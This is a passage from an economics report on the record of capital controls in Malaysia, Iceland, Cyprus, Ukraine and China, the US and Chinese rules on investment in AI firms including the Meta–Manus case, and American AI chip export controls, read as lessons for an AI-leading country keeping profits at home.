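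### Did the controls help Malaysia recover?

Many observers expected disaster. Moody's downgraded Malaysian debt, Morgan Stanley dropped the country from its international share index, and the extra interest on Malaysian bonds rose by more than two percentage points in September while it fell for most neighbouring countries. But the controls held. Kaplan and Rodrik cite IMF staff who found few reports of evasion, and no black market in foreign currency appeared.

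The controls' effect on the economy is harder to judge, because South Korea and Thailand recovered without them. Kaplan and Rodrik argue that the usual comparison of the three countries over the same period is unfair. By September 1998 South Korea and Thailand had been through IMF programmes and their interest rates had fallen to single digits, whereas the pressure on the ringgit was at its peak. They therefore compared Malaysia after September 1998 with South Korea and Thailand after each had called in the IMF.

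On that comparison Malaysia did better on almost every measure. *IMF Advice on Capital Flows* (Montiel 2020), a review for the IMF's evaluation office, reports that industrial output, factory jobs, real wages and share prices fell less in Malaysia than in South Korea, and interest rates fell more. But when Kaplan and Rodrik measured all three countries from September 1998, the results were mixed and generally less favourable to Malaysia.

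Which comparison is right depends on what would have happened to Malaysia without controls. If it was about to suffer what South Korea had suffered a year earlier, the comparison with shifted dates is right. If the whole region was already recovering, that comparison credits the controls with a recovery Malaysia would have had anyway. Kaplan and Rodrik adjusted for outside conditions such as falling American interest rates, but they could not observe how Malaysia would have done under an IMF program. Montiel adds that Malaysia differed from the other countries in many policies, so even a valid comparison would not isolate the effect of the controls.

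Abbas, in *Evaluating the Success of Malaysia's Exchange Controls (1998-99)*, compares Malaysia under the controls with Malaysia before them, with forecasts for 1999, and with the other crisis countries. He credits the controls with turning the stock market around and reducing the social costs of the crisis. However, the controls came 14 months after the crisis began, when share prices had already fallen by about 80%. Many of the investors most eager to leave had already gone, which made the controls easier to maintain.

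The controls also did political harm. Mahathir fired his deputy and rival, Anwar Ibrahim, within hours of fixing the exchange rate, and Kaplan and Rodrik think the controls made this easier. They also cite evidence that shares in companies connected to Mahathir rebounded more strongly than others.

### Iceland's trapped creditors

Iceland's three main banks grew quickly from 2004, mostly with money borrowed abroad. All three failed within ten days in the autumn of 2008, and the expected losses were several times the country's GDP. The government set up new banks to take over the domestic business and left foreign lenders with claims on what remained of the old ones.

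Iceland's central bank had already improvised limits on buying foreign currency and expected to drop them soon. The IMF insisted on formal controls as a condition of its loan, which came as a "bombshell" to the Icelandic authorities, according to *IMF Advice on Crisis-Driven Capital Controls in Europe* (Honohan, 2020). The controls were meant to stop the krona from falling further, because many households and firms had debts in foreign currency. The programme's documents included a promise to remove the controls within two years.

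A market for kronur soon appeared outside Iceland, where the currency typically traded at a discount of more than 50%. The discount gave exporters a way around the controls. Suppose a euro buys 150 kronur in Iceland and 300 abroad. An exporter who has earned €1m can buy 300m kronur offshore and bring them home, twice what an Icelandic bank would pay. The euros never reach Iceland, which needs them to pay for imports. The authorities closed this and other loopholes in 2009 and 2010. For example, they banned exporters from billing in kronur and stopped Icelanders from buying expensive goods abroad and then cancelling the purchase to leave the money there.

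Closing the gaps in the controls kept money in Iceland but did not reduce the amount that investors wanted to take out. Foreigners held kronur worth about 40% of GDP in 2009, and creditors of the failed banks, including a few American investment funds, had further claims on assets in Iceland. If they had all sold kronur at once, the currency would have collapsed again. The banks' complicated structures had hidden the size of the creditors' claims, and the government did not extend the controls to them until 2012.

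In 2015 Iceland's government announced a heavy tax on the failed banks' estates. Rather than pay it, the creditors agreed to a "stability contribution" worth 17% of GDP. Roughly speaking, they gave up most of their krona assets and could then take the rest out of the country.

A made-up example shows why the creditors might accept. Suppose a failed bank has assets of 100, of which 40 are in kronur. If the creditors all tried to sell their kronur together, the price might halve, and they might get 80 in total, but only after years of waiting. If they give up 30 of the 40 instead, they leave with 70 immediately. Most of the creditors had also bought their claims from the original lenders at a discount. A fund that had paid 20 for the whole claim would still make a large profit. Honohan thinks the settlement may even have given creditors better terms than a free market would have.

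The government treated other foreign holders of kronur differently. From 2011 they could sell their kronur at special auctions to buyers who brought foreign currency to Iceland for long-term investment. They got a worse exchange rate than the ordinary one, which amounted to an exit tax. From 2016 the proceeds of maturing bonds went into frozen accounts that paid less than market interest. The government lifted most controls in March 2017, though some investors who had refused its terms had to wait until early 2019.

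Economists still disagree about whether Iceland needed the controls. Baldursson, Portes and Thorlaksson argued that lifting them after a brief emergency was never a serious option, while Danielsson and Arnason called them unnecessary and unjustified. Honohan found no sign that IMF staff had foreseen at the start that the controls would give the government such a strong bargaining position against foreign creditors.

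By 2016 foreigners wanted to put money into Iceland again. The central bank required anyone placing new foreign money in krona deposits to keep 40% of it for a year in an account that paid no interest. If Icelandic deposits paid 6%, an investor with 100 would earn interest on only 60, a return of 3.6%. The rule appears to have shifted foreign money from deposits to shares more than it reduced the total, but that finding is disputed. The central bank cut the requirement to zero in March 2019.

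### Cyprus and Ukraine

Cyprus limited bank withdrawals and payments abroad in March 2013, when its two largest banks failed and large depositors lost much of their money. Individuals could withdraw up to €300 a day from each bank and take up to €1,000 in notes on each trip abroad. Total deposits still fell by almost 20% in the first year, partly because officials granted many exemptions. The controls also came too late to stop some large depositors from withdrawing all their money in 2012, which left bigger losses for those who stayed. Cyprus uses the euro, so its currency could not collapse, and Honohan doubts that the controls would have been necessary if the European Central Bank had been willing to lend.

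Ukraine's capital controls of 2008 to 2014 were easy to evade and propped up an overvalued exchange rate, which the government abandoned in February 2014. A year later, with war in the east, the currency fell from 16 to 24 per dollar in a week, and briefly to 34. The government imposed much stricter controls, raised interest rates and let the currency float. The currency recovered and traded between 20 and 29 per dollar for the next five years. Honohan credits the controls with stopping a panic, but only in combination with tighter monetary policy, a coherent budget and more credible reformers.

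### What the cross-country studies found

Single cases cannot show how often such controls work. Magud and colleagues scored the studies they reviewed on four criteria. On each criterion, a study earned 1 if it found that the controls had succeeded, −1 if it found that they had failed, and 0 if it did not address the criterion. They averaged the scores for each country, then calculated a second index by multiplying each score by 0.1, 0.5 or 1, depending on how rigorous the study's statistics were.

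Weighting studies by their rigor can reverse a result. Suppose a purely descriptive study and a moderately rigorous one find that a country's controls cut outflows, while a highly rigorous one finds that they did not. The plain average of the three results is 0.33, which counts as a success, but the weighted average is −0.13, which counts as a failure.

Magud and colleagues concluded that for outflow controls "there is Malaysia and there is everybody else". The evidence for this is thin. Apart from studies covering many countries, they had ten on outflow controls, of which five were about Malaysia, three about Spain and two about Thailand. Spain and Thailand scored higher than Malaysia on reducing the volume of outflows. Malaysia came first overall largely because its central bank gained more freedom to set interest rates.

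They had far more studies of inflow controls, 24 in all, including 11 about Chile. These controls generally shifted foreign money towards longer-term investments and gave central banks more freedom, but did not clearly reduce the net amount coming in.

Saborowski, Sanya and colleagues (2014), in *Effectiveness of Capital Outflow Restrictions*, studied when tightening outflow controls works. They analysed 37 emerging economies from 1995 to 2010 with a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts each of several variables from the past values of all of them. Tightening reduced net outflows if a country had a strong economy, good institutions or fairly comprehensive controls already in place, and any one of these was enough. Without them, tightening failed because foreigners stopped bringing money in, which offset the reduction in outflows.

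Bhargava, Bouis and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Controls in Times of Crisis*, separated controls that existed before a crisis from those introduced during it, using quarterly data on 27 countries that went through 63 financial crises between 1995 and 2017. They measured the money foreigners brought in minus what they took out, and how restrictive each country's rules had been a year earlier. The table shows their estimates of the immediate effects, relative to a more open country in a calm quarter.

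| Foreigners' net inflow, change in % of GDP | Calm quarter | Crisis quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Country with looser controls than the median | 0 | −13.3 |
| Country with tighter controls than the median | −8.5 | −8.9 |

In a crisis, inflows of foreign money fell by 13.3 percentage points in the more open countries and barely fell in the more restricted ones. But in calm times the restricted countries attracted 8.5 points less. Smaller inflows don't necessarily make a country poorer, and a steadier flow may be worth having, but a country that needs capital to build an industry gives up a good deal for that steadiness.

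Bhargava and colleagues found that countries that tightened outflow controls during a crisis did not see less money leave, and that easing limits on inflows did not reliably bring more in. New outflow controls were also associated with lower credit ratings, though the link faded after about five quarters.

Keynes and the American official Harry Dexter White, who designed the post-war monetary system, believed that capital controls work better if the sending and receiving countries apply them together. Ghosh, Qureshi and Sugawara, in *Regulating Capital Flows at Both Ends*, tested the idea using data on bank lending and investment from 31 countries to 76 others between 1995 and 2012. They compared the same pairs of countries over time, allowing for growth, interest rates and other influences.

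Flows were about 77% lower when the sending country moved from the loosest quarter of outflow controls to the strictest, and about 50% lower when the receiving country made a similar change in its inflow controls. Controls at both ends reduced flows further, but the second reduction applies only to what remains after the first, so a flow of 100 would fall to 23 and then to about 12. The estimates cover only flows that involve banks, and the model explains only about 5% of the changes in those flows.

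### Why cause is hard to isolate

Governments usually impose outflow controls when money is already leaving quickly. Suppose one country has a mild crisis, loses 5% of GDP and imposes no controls. Another faces a panic that would have cost it 20%, imposes controls and loses 12%. The controls saved the second country eight points of GDP, but it still lost seven points more than the first, so a simple comparison would make controls look harmful.

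Bhargava and colleagues tried to correct for this by first estimating which countries were likely to impose controls and then studying the part of the decision they could not predict. The results hardly changed, because governments in their sample tightened outflow controls in only 16 crisis episodes, too few to predict the decision well. Finding no benefit from new controls is therefore only weak evidence that there was none.

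The same problem affects the estimates for existing controls, though less severely, because countries adopted those rules before the crisis. China and India had such rules, but they also differed from open economies in many other ways. Ghosh and colleagues address the problem better by looking at flows from individual countries. A government seldom changes its rules because of the flow from one particular country, so if the two are linked, the flow is less likely to be the cause.

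Governments also tend to adopt many measures at once, as Ukraine did. Many databases record whether a rule exists but not how strictly officials enforce it. Montiel notes that such errors tend to make controls look ineffective even when they work. Results can also depend on which countries a researcher includes. The economist Michael Klein found that long-standing controls worked better than temporary ones, but Erten and Ocampo found the opposite when they dropped advanced countries from the sample, added developing ones and tested the types of control separately.

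### When the IMF accepts controls

The IMF's founders gave it no authority over members' capital controls, partly because they had seen volatile capital flows do great damage before the war. By the 1990s the IMF favoured freer movement of capital. In April 1997 its governing committee agreed to amend its rules to promote this, and it confirmed the plan that September, after the Asian crisis had begun (Jomo, 2023, *Malaysia's September 1998 Controls*). The amendment never took effect. In 1998 an IMF spokesman said that Malaysia's controls would not help build investors' confidence, but in 2008 the IMF required Iceland to adopt controls.

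In 2012 the IMF set out its Institutional View, which treats free movement of capital as the goal for countries with sound banks and institutions, but not for every country at all times. It says a government may temporarily limit a surge of inflows if its currency is not undervalued, its economy is running at full capacity and its reserves are adequate. The IMF gave less guidance on outflows until 2015, when it issued a short note based largely on its advice about inflows. In practice it has accepted outflow controls in a crisis, alongside wider reforms and with a plan for removing them.

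Montiel finds good evidence for the IMF's caution about opening up too early, but little for the strict conditions it attaches to inflow controls. He regards those conditions as a remnant of its old hostility to capital controls. IMF staff opposed Iceland's 2016 rule because inflows were still small. Icelandic officials replied that it may be too late to act once a surge is under way. In 2022 the IMF moved towards their position and accepted that a country may sometimes limit risky foreign borrowing before a surge begins.

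An older rule that matters more for ring-fencing bars members from restricting payments for current transactions without the IMF's approval. These include dividends and interest as well as payments for imports. An AI leader would therefore need approval to stop its AI companies from paying dividends abroad, but not to bar foreigners from buying their shares. The IMF would have little power to enforce the rule, because its influence comes mainly from lending and a country in an AI boom would not need a loan.

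### Controls in a boom

Malaysia, Iceland, Cyprus and Ukraine all used capital controls to stop investors from pulling money out during a slump, whereas an AI leader would face investors trying to put money in. In a panic, a control can protect investors from one another, since each loses less if nobody rushes to sell. In a boom, foreign investors would only lose from a control, and the government could not justify it as an emergency measure. They might therefore take longer to forgive it than the five quarters that Bhargava and colleagues observed.

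The studies of inflow controls are a better guide, and they are discouraging for a government that wants to keep AI profits at home. Such controls tend to push foreigners from short-term deposits towards longer-term investments, including shares. That helps a central bank that fears foreigners will suddenly withdraw their money. But foreigners collect AI profits through shares, so the shift would make it harder to keep those profits at home. Iceland's 40% rule, like the proposed Market Access Charge, would barely affect long-term investors.

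Broad, permanent controls are more promising. The more restricted countries gave up 8.5 points of GDP in calm times, which suggests that such rules do keep foreign money out. China would start with an advantage because it never dismantled its controls, while the United States has had no comparable system since 1974. Either country would still have to fund its data centres without the foreign money it turned away.

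Iceland's settlement would be hard to repeat. Its creditors held claims on failed banks, and without a deal they faced more years of waiting. Foreigners who couldn't take their money out of a booming AI company could wait while their shares rose, and might outlast the government that imposed the controls. Malaysia could shut down offshore trading in the ringgit because few people outside the region used it much, but the United States could not do the same to the dollar market in London.

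Other governments might help the leader limit inflows. In the early 1970s Japan and Western Europe offered to limit inflows from the United States if Washington tightened its own limits on outflows, and Washington refused. In an AI boom the leader would be the one receiving the capital. Governments short of capital for their own data centres might want to stop their savers from buying the leader's shares, and Ghosh and colleagues estimate that controls in the sending country are associated with a larger fall in flows than controls in the receiving country. The leader could expect less help from Singapore or the United Arab Emirates, whose state funds already own stakes in American AI companies.

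## China's controls on money and on its AI companies

China is the only leading AI power that already controls much of the money crossing its border. The United States dropped its limits in 1974. China loosened the controls it had under central planning but never removed them, and in 2026 it added rules meant to stop AI companies and their technology from leaving.

### How money leaves China legally

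A Chinese resident may change yuan into up to $50,000 worth of foreign currency a year, for purposes such as travel and study. A company that wants to buy a foreign business must register the deal with the state planning commission and the commerce ministry, or get their approval if the deal is sensitive, before a bank will sell it the currency.

Savers can invest abroad through approved channels. Some fund managers hold quotas for buying foreign assets, and a link between the mainland and Hong Kong stock exchanges lets mainland investors buy Hong Kong shares. When they sell, the money returns to their mainland accounts, so they cannot use the link to move savings off the mainland permanently.

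Foreigners who buy mainland shares through the approved channels are also limited to a combined 30% of any one company. This is the closest the Chinese system comes to keeping profits from foreigners, but it has a large gap. The limit does not apply to the Cayman Islands companies through which Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's biggest technology companies, sell shares in Hong Kong or New York.

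Payments for imports need no such approval. In 1996 China accepted the IMF rule against restricting payments for current transactions, so a bank will sell dollars to any importer with a genuine invoice.

### The test of 2015 and 2016

China's foreign reserves peaked at just under $4tn in June 2014. In August 2015, after a stock market crash, the central bank unexpectedly let the yuan fall by almost 2% in a day. Savers and companies expected it to fall further and rushed to buy dollars, which the central bank supplied to support the currency. Reserves fell by $513bn in 2015 and $320bn in 2016, and dropped below $3tn in January 2017. Part of the drop in reserves was a paper loss, because the dollar rose against the other currencies China held. Many companies also repaid dollar loans early, which reduced China's debts as well as its reserves.

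Families evaded the $50,000 limit by borrowing other people's allowances. Anyone who wanted $1m for a flat in Vancouver needed 20 allowances. Companies used trade, for example by overstating the price of imports. If a Chinese importer bought machine parts worth $1m, a friendly firm in Hong Kong could bill it for $1.5m. The importer's bank would sell it the full $1.5m, and the extra $500,000 would stay in Hong Kong. In January 2016 China's recorded imports from Hong Kong were about double those of a year earlier, although its total imports had fallen by almost a fifth.

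Unrecorded outflows from China came to roughly $200bn a year in 2015 and 2016, equal to nearly half the fall in its reserves. Some of that was statistical error, but the contrast with the American programmes of the 1960s is still marked, because unrecorded flows out of the United States did not clearly grow under those controls.

The government first made it expensive to bet against the yuan. It required banks to set aside reserves when they sold clients dollars for future delivery. In January 2016 the overnight interest rate on yuan borrowed in Hong Kong briefly reached 66.8%, apparently because Chinese state banks were buying up the supply. China squeezed the offshore market, which its own banks dominated, instead of banning it as Malaysia had done with its own.

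It then turned to company takeovers, which had become a major legal way to move money abroad. In November 2016 the currency regulator lowered the threshold for vetting transfers abroad from $50m to $5m. In December ministries warned that they would look closely at purchases of property, hotels, film studios and sports clubs. Non-financial outbound investment fell from $170bn in 2016 to $120bn in 2017, and the commerce ministry reported no new projects in property, sport or entertainment. Reserves recovered to $3.14tn by the end of 2017.

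The controls were only part of the reason less money left China. The dollar weakened in 2017 and the Chinese economy steadied, so fewer people wanted to move money out. But the sudden end of purchases in the sectors that officials had singled out is hard to explain without the controls. The controls also affected foreign companies in China, some of which complained that the new checks were delaying their dividends.

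China used its controls on money to stop savings from leaving the country, and an AI boom would cause much less capital flight. The controls also did not keep China's surplus at home, as its 2025 accounts showed. The government's ability to block a particular kind of deal does carry over to AI, but it depends on companies having to ask a state-controlled bank for dollars. A start-up does not have to do this if it moves its headquarters abroad and sells itself to a foreign buyer.

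### The American rule on investing in Chinese AI

President Biden ordered the first new barrier to American investment in Chinese AI in August 2023, and it took effect on 2 January 2025. It requires Americans to notify the Treasury of some investments in Chinese chip and AI companies, and bans others. The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) explains that the concern is partly the "intangible benefits that often accompany U.S. investments", such as introductions and management advice. The rule aims to keep certain Chinese companies from improving, whereas the 1963 tax protected gold reserves.

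The Treasury received about 100 notifications in the first 21 months. These cover only investments that went ahead legally, not those that investors never attempted. American venture capital had also been pulling back from China for years before the rule. The law firm Skadden, in a note to clients titled *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026), did not expect the changes in the new law to have a major impact on American investment abroad.

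The rule covers money held by foreign subsidiaries, as the 1968 limits on American companies did. The first fine under the rule involved a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi, an American company. The fund put about $92,000 into a Shanghai robotics and AI firm in April 2025, and Amidi failed to report the investment. The Treasury fined Amidi $200,000, more than twice the amount invested, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026).

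In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law and added Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba to the countries covered. The Treasury proposed the detailed rules on 22 October 2026. According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), the 2025 rule restricts AI investments partly according to how much computing went into training a system. The proposal drops that test and bans investment in any Chinese AI system, including the software that runs robots, drones and self-driving cars. Comments close on 7 December, and the law requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. The 2025 rule applies until then.

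Americans could still share in the profits of Chinese AI companies under the ban. Wiseman and Tang (2026) report in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that it would apply only to investments above $50,000 and exclude many financial ones, including stock purchases. Two Chinese AI developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. An American who buys a few of those shares gets part of any profit but gives the company no advice, so the exemption fits the rule's purpose.

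### Manus leaves China, and China objects

Manus is an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports for its users. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it launched Manus in March 2025. That spring Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, led a $75m investment in the company. Manus then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) says the move let its parent company get around American limits on investing in Chinese AI firms.

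The American Treasury looked into Benchmark's investment. Rhodium says the Treasury struggled to justify a review because the company had moved its legal home to Singapore, although China Money Network reports that the move came after the investment. The proposed rule would close this gap by considering where a company does most of its business and whether a Chinese person can direct its management, whatever its legal address.

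In late December 2025 Meta, the American owner of Facebook, bought Manus for more than $2bn. China's currency controls did not affect the deal, because an American company was paying the owners of a Singaporean one and no Chinese bank had to sell any dollars. An individual moving $2bn out of China would need 40,000 annual allowances.

Chinese officials opened an investigation soon after the announcement, and in spring 2026 the planning commission ordered Meta to undo the purchase on national security grounds. By June Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). In August Manus announced it was independent again. It told some users it would delete whatever they had produced since 29 December, the day Meta took over (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026).

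Meta maintained that its purchase of Manus had complied fully with the law, but it gave up the company, which was outside China, to satisfy a Chinese order. Singapore did not defend the sale. Its national development minister, Chee Hong Tat, said that China had broken no Singaporean law and that a company's home government decides whether it may leave (China Economic Review, *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal*, 2026). Singapore's position is valuable support for China's controls, because a founder gains little by moving to a country that will not contest an order to come back.

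### New rules for companies, people and models

China has since given the powers it used against Manus a firmer legal basis, through a regulation on outbound investment that took effect on 1 July 2026. It forbids Chinese investors abroad to use controlled technology or data without permission, including by passing it on through staff transfers and training events, according to Jennings (2026), in *Beijing asserts control over China's offshore tech transfers with landmark law*. Officials can order investors to unwind a deal, confiscate their gains and bar them from investing abroad for one to three years, according to *China's 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations*, a guide by the law firm Charltons. They can also fine investors up to 1% of the investment, but that is only $20m on a $2bn deal, so the order to unwind is the more serious threat.

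Detailed measures from the planning commission followed on 1 December, replacing rules from 2017. They cover individual residents as well as companies, and improve the reporting of large reinvestments by Chinese businesses overseas, according to Xinhua's *China issues revised administrative measures for outbound investment* (2026). The new reporting should help officials notice when a Chinese company shifts its assets into a foreign subsidiary.

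In October China also proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its list of those that companies may not export or may export only with permission. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or vital infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

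The draft covers running a restricted model on servers abroad but not selling foreigners access to it over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Britain similarly restricted exports of textile machines but not yarn. That distinction is harder to enforce for Chinese AI because many of the country's best models are already open-weight. The government wants to decide which models go abroad, but it does not seem to want to end open releases. In October, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

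The proposal closest to a capital control on AI is also the least certain. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that China planned to make its leading technology companies, including AI start-ups, get approval before accepting American money. The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* noted that no official had confirmed the plan, and no published rule appears to have followed by early December. If China adopts it, the United States and China will both be controlling the same flow of money. Ghosh and colleagues found that controls at both ends work better than controls at one, though here the two governments would be acting as rivals.

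China can already stop some foreign buyers without a new rule. In November 2026 its security reviewers barred SoftBank from buying the Chinese robotics business of the Swiss company ABB, according to EconoTimes' *China Blocks SoftBank's Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* (2026). SoftBank is Japanese, so China's concern is wider than American ownership.

### Which moves were retaliation

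Each government's rules look like an answer to the other's, but the record supports that reading in only a few cases.

| Date | Move | Was it a reply to the other government? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | American limits on investment in Chinese AI begin | No, they are part of a longer effort to slow China's military technology |
| April 2026 | China's cabinet approves the outbound investment regulation | Mostly no, since drafting had taken more than a year |
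| April 2026 | Bloomberg reports China's plan to vet American money | Possibly, but no official has confirmed the plan or its purpose |
| Spring 2026 | China orders Meta to give up Manus | No, it was a response to one company's departure and sale |
| June 2026 | China bans some exports to ten American firms | Yes, by the commerce ministry's own account |
| 16 October 2026 | China proposes new limits on technology exports | No, according to the ministry |
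| 22 October 2026 | Both governments publish new investment rules | No, both had been in preparation long before |
| 24 October 2026 | China objects to the American proposal | Yes, but only in words |

The clearest case came in June. After the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmakers BYD and NIO to its list of companies that it believes help the Chinese military, China banned exports of goods with military uses to ten American firms, including two rare earth companies, and barred Chinese buyers from purchasing the products of 46. One analyst called the export bans largely symbolic because most of the ten would not be doing business in China anyway, according to ANI's *China bans dual-use exports to MP Materials, USA Rare earth*.

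China's motive for the outbound regulation is less clear. The regulation was on the cabinet's legislative agenda for 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*, so China had begun work on it before Meta bought Manus. But it also prepares for retaliation. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that officials may investigate barriers that Chinese investors meet abroad and then restrict trade with the country responsible. They could use this power against the American investment rule, but they responded to the October proposal with a statement of "firm opposition", according to *China voices firm opposition to US proposal to expand outbound investment curbs* (2026) from CGTN, the state broadcaster's English service. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry called the export list routine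 and said that it targeted no country. Governments often say so, and the claim is only partly convincing because the list came during a contest over AI.

### Who replaced the American money

Chinese investors have filled much of the gap. The state set up a national AI fund in early 2025 with 60bn yuan, about $8.2bn. *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different* (Zhang, 2026) reported in June that the fund was close to investing in DeepSeek's first round of outside funding. Alibaba has reportedly invested in most of the leading Chinese labs, partly by giving them credits that tie them to its cloud service. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reported that in October DeepSeek was raising at least $12bn with Tencent's backing, more than the national fund's starting capital.

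However, smaller Chinese firms may find it harder than DeepSeek, the country's best-known lab, to replace foreign investors. Even DeepSeek's round was less than a fifth of the $65bn that Anthropic raised in May 2026. The American rule explains only part of that difference, because Anthropic also had far more revenue and could raise money from investors almost anywhere.

Neither government has clearly kept wealth at home. The American rule was never meant to, and it costs American investors any gains they would have made on private Chinese companies. China's order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus cancelled the foreign investors' gain, but the Chinese founders and staff probably owned most of the shares and so lost more. Manus was worth about $500m when Benchmark invested, according to reports in 2025. At that valuation the $75m bought about 15% of the company, which would have been worth at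 least $300m at Meta's price.

They may recover it. Peng reports that Manus raised more than $500m in October, is reopening its Beijing office and is hiring heavily. At least the engineers' wages will be paid in China again. The amount raised does not show what the company is worth, so it is impossible to tell whether its owners ended up better off than if they had sold to Meta.

Even if Chinese investors replace American ones, some of the profits still belong to foreigners. Prosus, a Dutch investment company, owned a little under a quarter of Tencent in 2025, and other foreigners own part of the rest. If Tencent buys 10% of an AI lab, Prosus's shareholders indirectly own more than 2% of the lab. Americans can also own part of it by buying Tencent shares.

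The larger risk for China is that founders leave earlier. Manus had offices, staff and a product in China before it moved, which gave officials grounds to treat it as Chinese. An engineer who expects the same treatment can start the company abroad, before there is any investment to register or technology to protect. China would then have no sale to block, and would lose the jobs and know-how along with the profits.

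## American controls on AI chips

The United States has spent four years trying to keep its best AI chips out of China. The main rules date from October 2022. Developers need thousands of these chips to train a large model, and many more to run it for customers. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

The first aim of the American chip controls was strategic. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an effort to "strangle" China's AI and supercomputing industries. China's policy of military-civil fusion gives its army access to the best commercial technology, so American officials thought they could not keep chips from the army while selling them to companies. The controls were not meant to keep profits at home, since they gave up profits on Chinese sales for the sake of a lead in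 AI.

### Thresholds, and chips built to fit under them

The 2022 rules required a licence, which officials would normally refuse, for any chip that passed two thresholds. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for the links that chips use to exchange data when they train a model together.

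The controls covered only chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing speed and the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia made two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that computed as fast as its best products but had slower links.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed, GB/s | Under the 2022 rules | Under the 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
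| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free to export | Licence needed |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | Free to export | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Free to export until April 2025 |

According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, officials relied too heavily on link speed and underestimated what a developer could do by combining many weaker chips, however inefficiently. They closed this loophole in October 2023, but Chinese firms had been buying H800s until then. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train the model on which it built R1.

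The 2023 rules dropped the test of link speed between chips and added a measure of performance relative to chip area, so that a company could not avoid the controls by splitting a powerful chip into several small ones. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored just below a new performance threshold of 2,400. It was slow at training models, but its fast memory made it good at running trained ones.

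In December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted exports of the high-speed memory that AI chips need. It also blacklisted 140 more companies in China and other Asian countries, and exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands if they adopted similar controls, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. The United States needed their help because Japanese and Dutch firms make much of the equipment for producing advanced chips.

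### A rule for every country

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration extended its licensing rules for AI chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. All other countries, including India and Switzerland, were each limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, unless the buyer got special approval.

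The rule was partly meant to stop chips and computing power from reaching China through third countries. It also came closer than any other American measure to keeping the AI industry itself at home. A large American cloud company would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing in the United States to get general approval to build abroad.

Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the middle tier. The European Commission immediately objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Rhodium Group's *All In*, on the 2023 rules, had already described American policy as a bet that industry and partners would eventually stop resisting. This time the Trump administration gave way, announcing in May 2025 that it would not enforce the three-tier rule after protests from industry and allies, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim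 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions. It did not formally remove most of the rule, including the part that covered the trained parameters of AI models, until November 2026.

### From refusing chips to taking a cut

The new administration was less consistent about China itself. It stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the sales to China that it allowed. In December, President Trump approved sales of the H200, which scores nearly seven times as high as the H20, in return for 25% of the revenue. Nvidia still cannot sell its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China.

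Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told members of Congress a year later that Trump had first asked for 50% and settled on 25% after Huang proposed 15% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had defended the H20 sales by arguing that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which was almost the opposite of the case for the 2022 rules. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, objected that the government should not gamble with national security to raise revenue.

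The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a 2018 law forbids fees for export licence applications, so the government collects the charge as an import tariff. The chips travel from Taiwan to the United States for inspection and incur a 25% tariff there before going on to China. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the legal basis for this debatable. The same rules limit sales to China to half the volume sold to American customers, or about 900,000 chips by an estimate the post cites.

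How the controls affect who gets the money depends on whether Nvidia can raise its price. Suppose a chip costs $30 to make and sells for $100, the price stays the same, and foreigners own 18% of Nvidia.

| Government's cut | US Treasury | American shareholders | Foreign shareholders | Total kept in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $57.40 | $12.60 | $57.40 |
| 15% | $15 | $45.10 | $9.90 | $60.10 |
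| 25% | $25 | $36.90 | $8.10 | $61.90 |
| 50% | $50 | $16.40 | $3.60 | $66.40 |

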